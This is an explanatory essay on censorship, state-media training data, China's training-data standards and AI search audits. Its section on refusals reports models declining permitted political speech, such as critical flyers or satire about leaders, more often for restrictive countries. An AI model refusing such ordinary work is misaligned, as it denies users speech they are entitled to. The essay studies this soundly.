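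Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what happens when censorship becomes easy to bypass. They recruited about 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave a random selection of them 18 months' free use of a tool for bypassing the Great Firewall, the system China uses to block foreign websites. The tool normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up. Nearly half of the students given the tool never used it, and almost none of the others spent any time on blocked foreign news sites.

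Some of the students with the tool also got four months of encouragement. Newsletters introduced them to blocked news sites, and in each of four quizzes they could earn $2.50 for an answer that was on the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition. These students kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped, and about 23% of those newly exposed to it paid to keep their access when the free period ended. The encouraged students knew more about censored events and were more sceptical of the government and more pessimistic about economic growth. In a ranking that combined all these outcomes, the median student moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

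Fear is a poor explanation for the students' initial lack of interest, since such small rewards overcame it. The students also knew that the tool logged their browsing, yet 77% of the men and 62% of the women used it to look at pornography. Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated what uncensored news was worth, and Yang told the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look."

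The students' knowledge spread only a little. If a student who actively read foreign news knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly.

A sudden and visible block can increase access to censored information. On September 29, 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, China blocked Instagram. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts used app downloads and posts tagged with locations in mainland China to track what Instagram's users did next. Millions of people got software to evade the firewall so they could keep using Instagram. The same software gave them access to Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years, and some previously apathetic users began to discuss the protests. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. It depends more on habit than on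 anger at the censor, and they don't conclude that censorship usually fails.

*Resilience to Online Censorship* (2020), also by Roberts, lists three things that help people resist censorship: knowing about it, having a reason to look for the missing information, and having the means to get it. People who ask an AI system a question often don't know about the censorship, and unlike Instagram's users, they have no disrupted habit to alert them to it.

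The Beijing experiment suggests that few users would turn off a filter, even if they could, unless the service also told them what kind of source they were missing. This is a guess, because the experiment studied students and newspapers, and its results may not apply to AI systems.

### Text that never reaches the sources

Fear and friction affect a model mainly by changing what people write. Yang and Roberts (2021) studied an early case in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*. China has blocked all of Chinese-language Wikipedia since May 2015, which reduced the site's traffic by about three million page views a day. After an earlier block in 2005, even contributors outside the mainland wrote less because they had fewer readers.

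Baidu Baike, a site similar to Wikipedia run by a Chinese company, had 16 million entries by 2019, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia. It reviews edits before publishing them and requires editors to register their real names. Pages on sensitive subjects, such as national leaders, may cite only government media. The site had no page on the "June 4th Incident", the crackdown on the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry called "June Fourth Movement", they got an error.

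Baidu Baike's size made it attractive as training data. Yang and Roberts compared word embeddings that other researchers had made from Baidu Baike and Chinese-language Wikipedia with the same method. Words that often occur together get similar embeddings, so the position of "democracy" relative to words like "stability" and "chaos" shows how a source tends to portray it. If "democracy" has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to "stability" and 0.3 to "chaos", the portrayal leans positive. The two encyclopedias differed significantly in how they portrayed democracy, freedom, protest, and people and events in Chinese history.

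Yang and Roberts then trained programs to label news headlines as positive or negative. The programs had the same training examples and differed only in their embeddings, but they gave significantly different labels to headlines on these subjects.

Developers of language models no longer rely on such embeddings. The two encyclopedias also differed in their writers, not only their rules, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of censorship. The damage to Wikipedia still matters because it leaves every developer, including those outside China, with less uncensored Chinese text.

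### State media in training data

Flooding reaches a model more directly. Waight, Yang and colleagues collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas for *State media control influences large language models* (2026). They then searched for long passages from these articles in CulturaX, an open training collection derived from Common Crawl.

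About 3.1 million of the collection's 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched, 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the matching share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a blocklist of such sites would miss most of this text.

To test the text's effect on a model, Waight and colleagues further pretrained Llama 2 13B, a fairly small open-weight model. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media with similar topics and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two collections had weaker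 effects in the same direction. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country.

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model this way, so Waight and colleagues instead asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing which language each prompt had been in. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% on questions unrelated to China.

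The researchers also studied 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. The less free a country's press was, the more the answers in its language tended to favour its government, compared with answers in English. GPT-3.5 is now old, but the researchers repeated their main tests on newer models and found the same patterns.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single study is conclusive. People who write in Chinese may write more favorably about China without any instruction from the state. The best evidence against this explanation is the gap between scripted and unscripted news, because both came from state-controlled media and covered similar events. Nobody outside the companies knows how closely the Llama experiment resembles commercial training.

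ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that the team found no evidence that governments intended to influence chatbots. The slant may therefore be a by-product of propaganda meant for people. State outlets often leave their articles free to read, so the imbalance could grow as more independent newspapers block AI crawlers.

State media make up an even larger share of the text in some smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of 118 million state media articles, puts the share as high as 17.8% of web data for Uyghur.

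Some developers filter this material out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers took special steps against Russian state propaganda. They argue that Russian law suppresses dissent on subjects such as LGBT rights, so Russian web pages reflect what people may legally publish rather than a freely formed consensus. They also note that Latvia's media regulator has restricted domains linked to Russian state-controlled media.

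This filter targets a viewpoint, as does the censorship it is meant to correct. The argument for it is that the pool of text was already biased. But deleting pages can't bring back the dissent that Russians never published, and it also removes the views of people who sincerely agree with their government. Deleting all state media could remove more than a sixth of the Uyghur text available to a model. Giving state articles less weight, or labelling them with their source, would preserve the ordinary facts in them.

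### Rules on training data

China also regulates training data directly. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services offered to the public, took effect on November 1, 2025. It requires developers to filter in several steps:

1. *Check each source before collecting from it.* A source can be a website, a supplier or an open dataset. If a random sample shows that more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer must not collect from it.
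2. *Check again after collection.* The same 5% limit applies.
3. *Filter everything that remains.* Developers may use keywords, classifiers and manual checks. The recommended keyword list has at least 10,000 entries and gets weekly updates.
4. *Test the result.* In a manual check of at least 4,000 random items, 96% must pass. In an automated check of at least a tenth of the data, 98% must pass.

The 5% limit can discard a lot of harmless text. If 600 of a forum's 10,000 pages break the rules, the developer loses all 10,000, including 9,400 acceptable ones. If only 400 did, the developer could keep the forum and remove just those pages. A forum with open political discussion could therefore lose its cooking pages too.

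The standard lists 29 kinds of illegal and unhealthy content. Restrictions on many of them, such as promoting terrorism, sex discrimination and disclosing trade secrets, would be unremarkable in other countries. Others include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and "harming the national image". The last fails the viewpoint test because a page that flattered the national image would not be filtered out. The standard therefore combines ordinary safety filtering with political censorship, and a developer could use one classifier for both.

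The standard's stated purpose is to set a safety baseline, because generative AI has created many new risks. Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other organisations helped draft it.

To comply, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a second set that it should answer. The second set has to include questions about China's political system, history and heroes, so developers can't make the model avoid politics altogether. It has to discuss these subjects using what it learned from filtered text.

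It is unclear how strictly China enforces these rules. The introduction to the English translation casts doubt on whether the tougher requirements are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so fiercely. A related standard deals specifically with pretraining data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the draft as *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. The translation explains that the standard's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. China issued the final version in April 2025, but CSET had found no public copy of the full text when it published the translation.

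In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that secretly train models to produce "ideologically motivated distortions". Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the Commission's premise speculative. Someone would also have to decide which answers count as distorted, and an official who did so could end up favouring a viewpoint.

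### Refusals to criticise governments

Restrictions can also apply while a model answers. The Chinese standard requires services to screen what users type, and developers in many countries train models to refuse certain requests.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) measured such refusals. The Board is an independent body, funded by Meta through a trust, that reviews the company's decisions about content. In March 2026 it sent seven kinds of request to ten models from six companies, including one of Meta's. The requests concerned four leaders or institutions in each of ten places. Five of the places enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The Board sent each request five times, in English and from an Australian internet address, and got 13,524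 usable replies.

| Request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Critical protest flyer or satirical limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Satire or argument endorsing violence | 94% | 92% |

The difference for flyers and limericks is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain because the study covered only ten places. The Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places as for the others, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 27. Its figures for individual models are less reliable. For example, according to the text, Gemini 3 Flash refused none of these requests, but in a table it refused a quarter of those about Taiwan.

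The study can't show that input filtering caused the refusals, and the Board says it could not determine the cause. A model that had never read criticism of a king might write a vague or inaccurate flyer instead of refusing. At least one model that refused had evidently read criticism of the government involved. Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, but when asked whether to support the Chinese Communist Party, it mentioned human rights abuses in Xinjiang and Tibet.

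Taiwan protects free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, so local law alone doesn't explain the refusals. The models may have learned from their training text that Taiwan is a sensitive subject, or their developers may have trained them to be careful about it.

Some refusals may come from concern for the user's safety. When models advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive places. The companies' stated policies also differ. Anthropic says it trains Claude to be "politically even-handed", while xAI aims to "maximize" users' control. Most of the companies tell users to obey local laws.

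Researchers could tell some of these causes apart by giving a model accurate articles about a leader and repeating the request. A model that lacked only the facts should then write the flyer. Similarly, the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data could answer biology questions once they were given the right abstract. A model trained to refuse would probably still refuse, even with the articles.

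The explanations models give for refusing reveal little about the cause. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four out of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president, once citing a rule that covered "any political figure, regardless of country", but it wrote one against Donald Trump every time. The Board wants companies to disclose government requests that affect their models and to tell users which country's restriction caused a refusal. Companies could do this for rules they apply deliberately, but they may not know about restrictions a model picked up from its training text.

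## Filter bubbles, echo chambers and filters that everyone shares

A state's blocklist leaves everyone in the country with the same gaps, but the American activist Eli Pariser worried about filters that leave each person with different gaps. In 2011 he introduced the term *filter bubble* for the material someone sees when search engines and social networks tailor results to their past behaviour. Two neighbours could search Google for the same words and get different pages, and neither would know what the other had seen.

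### Missing voices and distrusted voices

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher Nguyen separates two problems that people often confuse. In an *epistemic bubble*, people don't hear relevant voices because their sources leave them out, perhaps by accident. Nguyen imagines someone who gets all their news from reliable professors of aesthetics. This person would hear about every new opera but might miss the country's slide into fascism. Pariser's filter bubbles are epistemic bubbles that technology creates.

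In an *echo chamber*, people may hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. Nguyen draws on research about the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, whose attacks on the mainstream media gave listeners a reason to dismiss its reports before hearing them. Showing people the evidence they have missed can burst an epistemic bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber.

A filtered model mostly resembles someone in an epistemic bubble. Supplying the missing text was enough to fill the gap for the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data, but it might not be enough for a model that discounts certain sources. Khan and colleagues found that models chose articles from right-leaning outlets more often when the articles carried another outlet's name. Fetching more pages from those outlets would do little to change such a model's answers.

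The comparison with echo chambers is loose, because Nguyen defines them as communities whose members vouch for one another. But it matters when researchers give a model the missing pages and ask again, which they could do to find out why it refuses to criticise governments. If the answer doesn't change, the model may distrust the source, or it may have reasonably found the pages unconvincing.

### How much people filter for themselves

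Personalised search isolates people less than Pariser feared. Yang reviews audits of ordinary search engines, which found that Google's results tended to lean slightly left and to favour a few popular news outlets, whatever the user's politics or personalisation settings. In 2023, Ronald Robertson and colleagues reported that, around two US elections, the news people chose to read was more partisan than the news Google showed them.

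*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a small check from 2025 that also found little personalisation. The researchers ran 100 queries both from a researcher's signed-in browser and from an automated tool with no user history. The signed-in results resembled the automated ones about as closely as two automated runs resembled each other. Because the check used only one researcher's account, it can't rule out stronger effects for other people.

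People also narrow their results by the words they type. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 experiments with 9,906 participants. People's search terms tended to match what they already believed, so someone who suspected that caffeine was unhealthy was more likely to search for its risks. The correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.24 on six assigned topics, and 0.34 in an experiment where people chose a food or drink they were unsure about. Only 8% of the people in that experiment said they had been trying to confirm a belief.

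To test whether search terms affect opinions, Leung and Urminsky assigned them at random. Some people searched Google for "nuclear energy is good" and others for "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' opinions differed by 1.39 standard deviations in the direction of their assigned terms. The gaps on the other five topics ranged from 0.29 to 1.08 standard deviations. In a follow-up on caffeine, everyone saw the same results, but the groups believed they came from different search terms. Their opinions didn't differ, so the results must have caused the earlier gap.

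ChatGPT had a similar effect. Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people an answer from GPT-3.5 to one of two opposing queries. Opinions on nuclear energy, petrol prices and crime differed between the two groups by about half a standard deviation, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view. The paper also reports a statistically significant effect of 0.1 for caffeine, which is implausible with so few people and probably a misprint.

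Asking people to correct for their own search terms helped only partly. A second search did not weaken the link between their earlier and later beliefs. Asking them beforehand to imagine the results of the opposite search roughly halved the gap in opinions about caffeine, from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale.

Broader answers changed people's opinions. In one experiment, 793 people asked a custom chatbot how age affects mental abilities. One version gave the most relevant answer, and the other covered several perspectives. Both had a limit of about 250 words. People who got the broader answer viewed ageing more positively, with an average score of 3.98 compared with 3.40 for the other group, and found the answers just as useful and relevant. A custom search engine that mixed in broader results also shifted opinions.

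These experiments measured whether beliefs changed, not whether they became more accurate. An instruction to give both sides could also create the false balance that Cao and Sun described. Still, an AI search service already splits a question into several searches, so it could easily add one for the opposite claim and have the model weigh the results.

Biased search results can strongly sway people who know little about a subject. In *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), researchers randomly gave people AI search results for or against ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters list candidates in order of preference. They also varied whether the AI's tone was neutral or flattering. The slant strongly affected people's attitudes, while flattery had a smaller effect. People who had already come across ranked-choice voting were less affected by both. People who thought of machines as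 inherently objective were more swayed by the slant, but those who already trusted AI were less swayed by it, which is hard to explain.

### One filter for everyone

A filter bubble differs from person to person, but a model's training filter is the same for all its users. Suppose five people research a question, and each independently has a 20% chance of missing an important fact. The chance that all five miss it is 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or about one in 3,000. If all five instead rely on the same model, and there is a 20% chance that its filter removed the fact, the chance that all five miss it is 20%. Each person's chance of missing the fact is the same in both cases, but the group's is much higher with the shared model, because if one person misses the fact, the others do too and can't supply it.

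Even when people share only part of a filter, they can be much more likely to all miss the same fact. Suppose a shared filter removes a fact 10% of the time, and each of five people independently misses it in one-ninth of the remaining cases. Each person's total risk of missing it is 20%, and the chance that all five miss it is about 10%. More careful reading can't reduce either risk below 10%, because readers can't recover a fact that the shared filter removed.

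A shared filter also makes agreement less informative. Nguyen borrows the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of someone who reads several copies of the same newspaper and becomes more confident in a headline with each copy. Suppose five independent sources are each right 80% of the time, and all answer "yes" to a question where "yes" and "no" seemed equally likely. The odds of "yes" rise to 4<sup>5</sup>, or 1,024 to 1. Five copies of one source raise them only to 4 to 1.

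Nguyen accepts that agreement can be evidence even when people aren't fully independent, if they had good reasons for trusting the same source. If five companies test an archive separately and all choose it, their agreement is evidence that the archive is good. Their agreement shows very little if they all use it because it is free.

AI search results vary at random. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same queries twice at the same moment, the two sets of sources in Google's AI Overviews overlapped by 0.66 on average (1 means identical), compared with 0.78 for ordinary search results. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues asked five AI search systems questions with three possible answers: yes, no or mixed. Even with randomness set as low as each system allowed, between 9% and 27% of answers changed within five minutes.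 Two people who ask the same question may therefore read different pages, which gives them a little of the protection that independent readers have, but neither will find a page that never entered the search index.

A shared filter is easier to study than personal bubbles because researchers can do it from a single computer, without needing to see what many different people see. Once someone finds a fault in a shared filter, one correction helps everyone.

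A company can also change the filter for everyone at once. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same queries on Google in 2024 and 2025. The share of Covid queries that produced an AI Overview rose from 1% to 66%. They link this rise to President Trump's reversal of US policy on online misinformation. That is possible, but they compared only two periods, and Google was also expanding AI Overviews to other subjects and more than 200 new countries during that time. The Covid figures also come from only 74 queries.

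### Bubbles that differ by product

People who use different AI services may get quite different sources. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, put 11,000 real search queries to four systems: GPT-4o mini without web search, the same model with web search, Google's AI Overviews, and ordinary Google search. They use the term "answer bubble" to describe how the same question can lead to different information on each system.

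The 100 domains cited most in Google's AI Overviews and the 100 cited most in its ordinary results had a Jaccard similarity of 68%, meaning that 68% of the domains on either list were on both. GPT's similarity to each was only about 25%. Social media and forums supplied 13.4% of citations in ordinary search and 8.5% in AI Overviews, but only 0.1% in GPT's answers.

Individual queries produced even less overlap. Across thousands of queries, Grossman and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.18 between the pages in AI Overviews and those in ordinary Google results, about the same as two lists of ten pages with three in common. The similarity between AI Overviews and Gemini was 0.11, although Google makes both.

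But ordinary search engines also disagree with one another, so someone who has only ever used Google has always been in a kind of answer bubble. On a measure of overlap that gives more weight to the top results, Google and Bing scored 0.14 on a sample of 100 queries, while Google's ordinary results and its AI Overviews scored 0.23 on the full set.

An answer can draw on a narrower range of sources than its citations suggest. Huang and colleagues used one model to split each answer into claims and another to estimate how well each cited page supported them. In AI Overviews, pages from social media and forums scored 22 percentage points below the average for the pages cited in the same answer, while Wikipedia scored 5 points above it. A reader who sees Reddit among the sources may therefore overestimate how much Reddit contributed to the answer. Few readers would find this out by checking the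 sources. In a Pew study that Huang and colleagues cite, people clicked a source inside an AI summary in only 1% of visits.

Answers based on web searches also contained fewer signs of doubt. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of GPT's answers without search, 1.5% with search and 1.0% of AI Overviews. But words such as "always" and "never" also fell, from 1.0% without search to 0.7% with search and 0.5% in AI Overviews, so the overall shift towards certainty was smaller than the drop in hedging alone suggests. A model that has just found a reliable source may also be right to hedge less.

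### How AI search can be both broader and narrower

Several audits found that AI search draws on less prominent sites than ordinary search does. Grossman and colleagues counted how often each system's sources were among the 1,000 most popular websites.

| | Ordinary Google search | AI Overviews | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 37.8% | 36.5% | 27.9% |
| Top-ranked source only | 52.7% | 40.0% | 32.6% |

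Kirsten and colleagues found that 53% of the domains in AI Overviews were not in Google's top ten results for the same query, and 27% were not in its top 100. Zhang and colleagues found that citations from all six AI services they studied were spread more evenly across domains than the results from Google and Bing.

Other audits found the opposite. Aral and colleagues report that AI Overviews linked to the 1,000 most popular sites more often than ordinary search results did, and to less popular sites less often. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues asked three AI models and Google News for articles on 24 topics every day for a week. Google News returned articles from about 20 outlets per topic, compared with 11 for GPT-4o mini, 13 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 15 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, although Gemini's shortfall could be due to chance. Describing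 the user as rich or poor, young or old, or left- or right-wing didn't change the overall pattern.

Both kinds of finding can be true, partly because a service can cite many sites overall while showing each reader only a few. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) describes an audit of four AI services in which a few domains received many citations and many others received hardly any.

Suppose 100 people each ask a different question. An ordinary search engine shows them all the same ten large sites, while an AI service shows each person Wikipedia and two specialist sites that nobody else sees.

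| | Ordinary search | AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Sites each person sees | 10 | 3 |
| Different sites across all answers | 10 | 201 |
| Share of citations going to the top site | 10% | 33% |
| Concentration index (HHI) | 1,000 | 1,133 |

The AI service cites twenty times as many sites, but each person sees fewer of them, and its citations are more concentrated by the index that Zhou and colleagues used. An auditor would find the AI service more diverse when counting different sites, but less diverse when looking at single answers or the largest site's share.

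The way researchers average their results also affects what they find. Aral and colleagues calculated the share of popular sites for each query and then averaged those shares. When they checked the domains from all the results against a list of the million most popular, slightly more of those from AI Overviews were missing, 23.3% compared with 21.2%. This suggests that AI Overviews favour obscure sites, which is the opposite of their main finding.

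Subject matter explains some of the remaining disagreement. Minici and colleagues studied only news, where AI services rely heavily on a few outlets, partly because many publishers block them. News made up only 9% of the citations in Yang's data, so a service could favour a handful of newspapers and still send people to thousands of small sites about cooking or software. Companies' own interests also matter. Google's AI Overviews cited YouTube and other Google sites more often than its ordinary results did. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found that the most visible sources in Baidu's Chinese-language AI answers were mainly Baidu's own sites.

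More sites don't necessarily mean more information. Kirsten and colleagues had a language model list the main concepts relevant to each query and check which ones each system mentioned. Ordinary Google results covered 78% on average, and the AI systems covered between 71% and 78%. On the queries where the systems agreed least, many of them ambiguous or badly worded, ordinary search covered a median of 67%, compared with 55% for AI Overviews.

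Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews contained less varied information than ordinary results. However, they compared the sentences of a single AI answer with snippets from different websites. Sentences written as one text usually resemble one another more than snippets by ten authors do, so some of the difference comes from the format.

The loss of visible disagreement may matter more than the number of sites. For the questions with three possible answers, Kirsten and colleagues also labelled each of Google's top ten results as yes, no or mixed. All ten had the same label for only 16% of the questions, so a person reading the list would usually see some disagreement. An AI system gives one answer, which can describe the dispute (26% of the answers were mixed), but the reader depends on the system to mention it.

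Competition between services may not improve their choice of sources. Yang analysed 1,534 cases in which people picked the better of two AI answers that cited news. Neither the quality of the news outlets nor their political leaning had a detectable effect on which answer people preferred.
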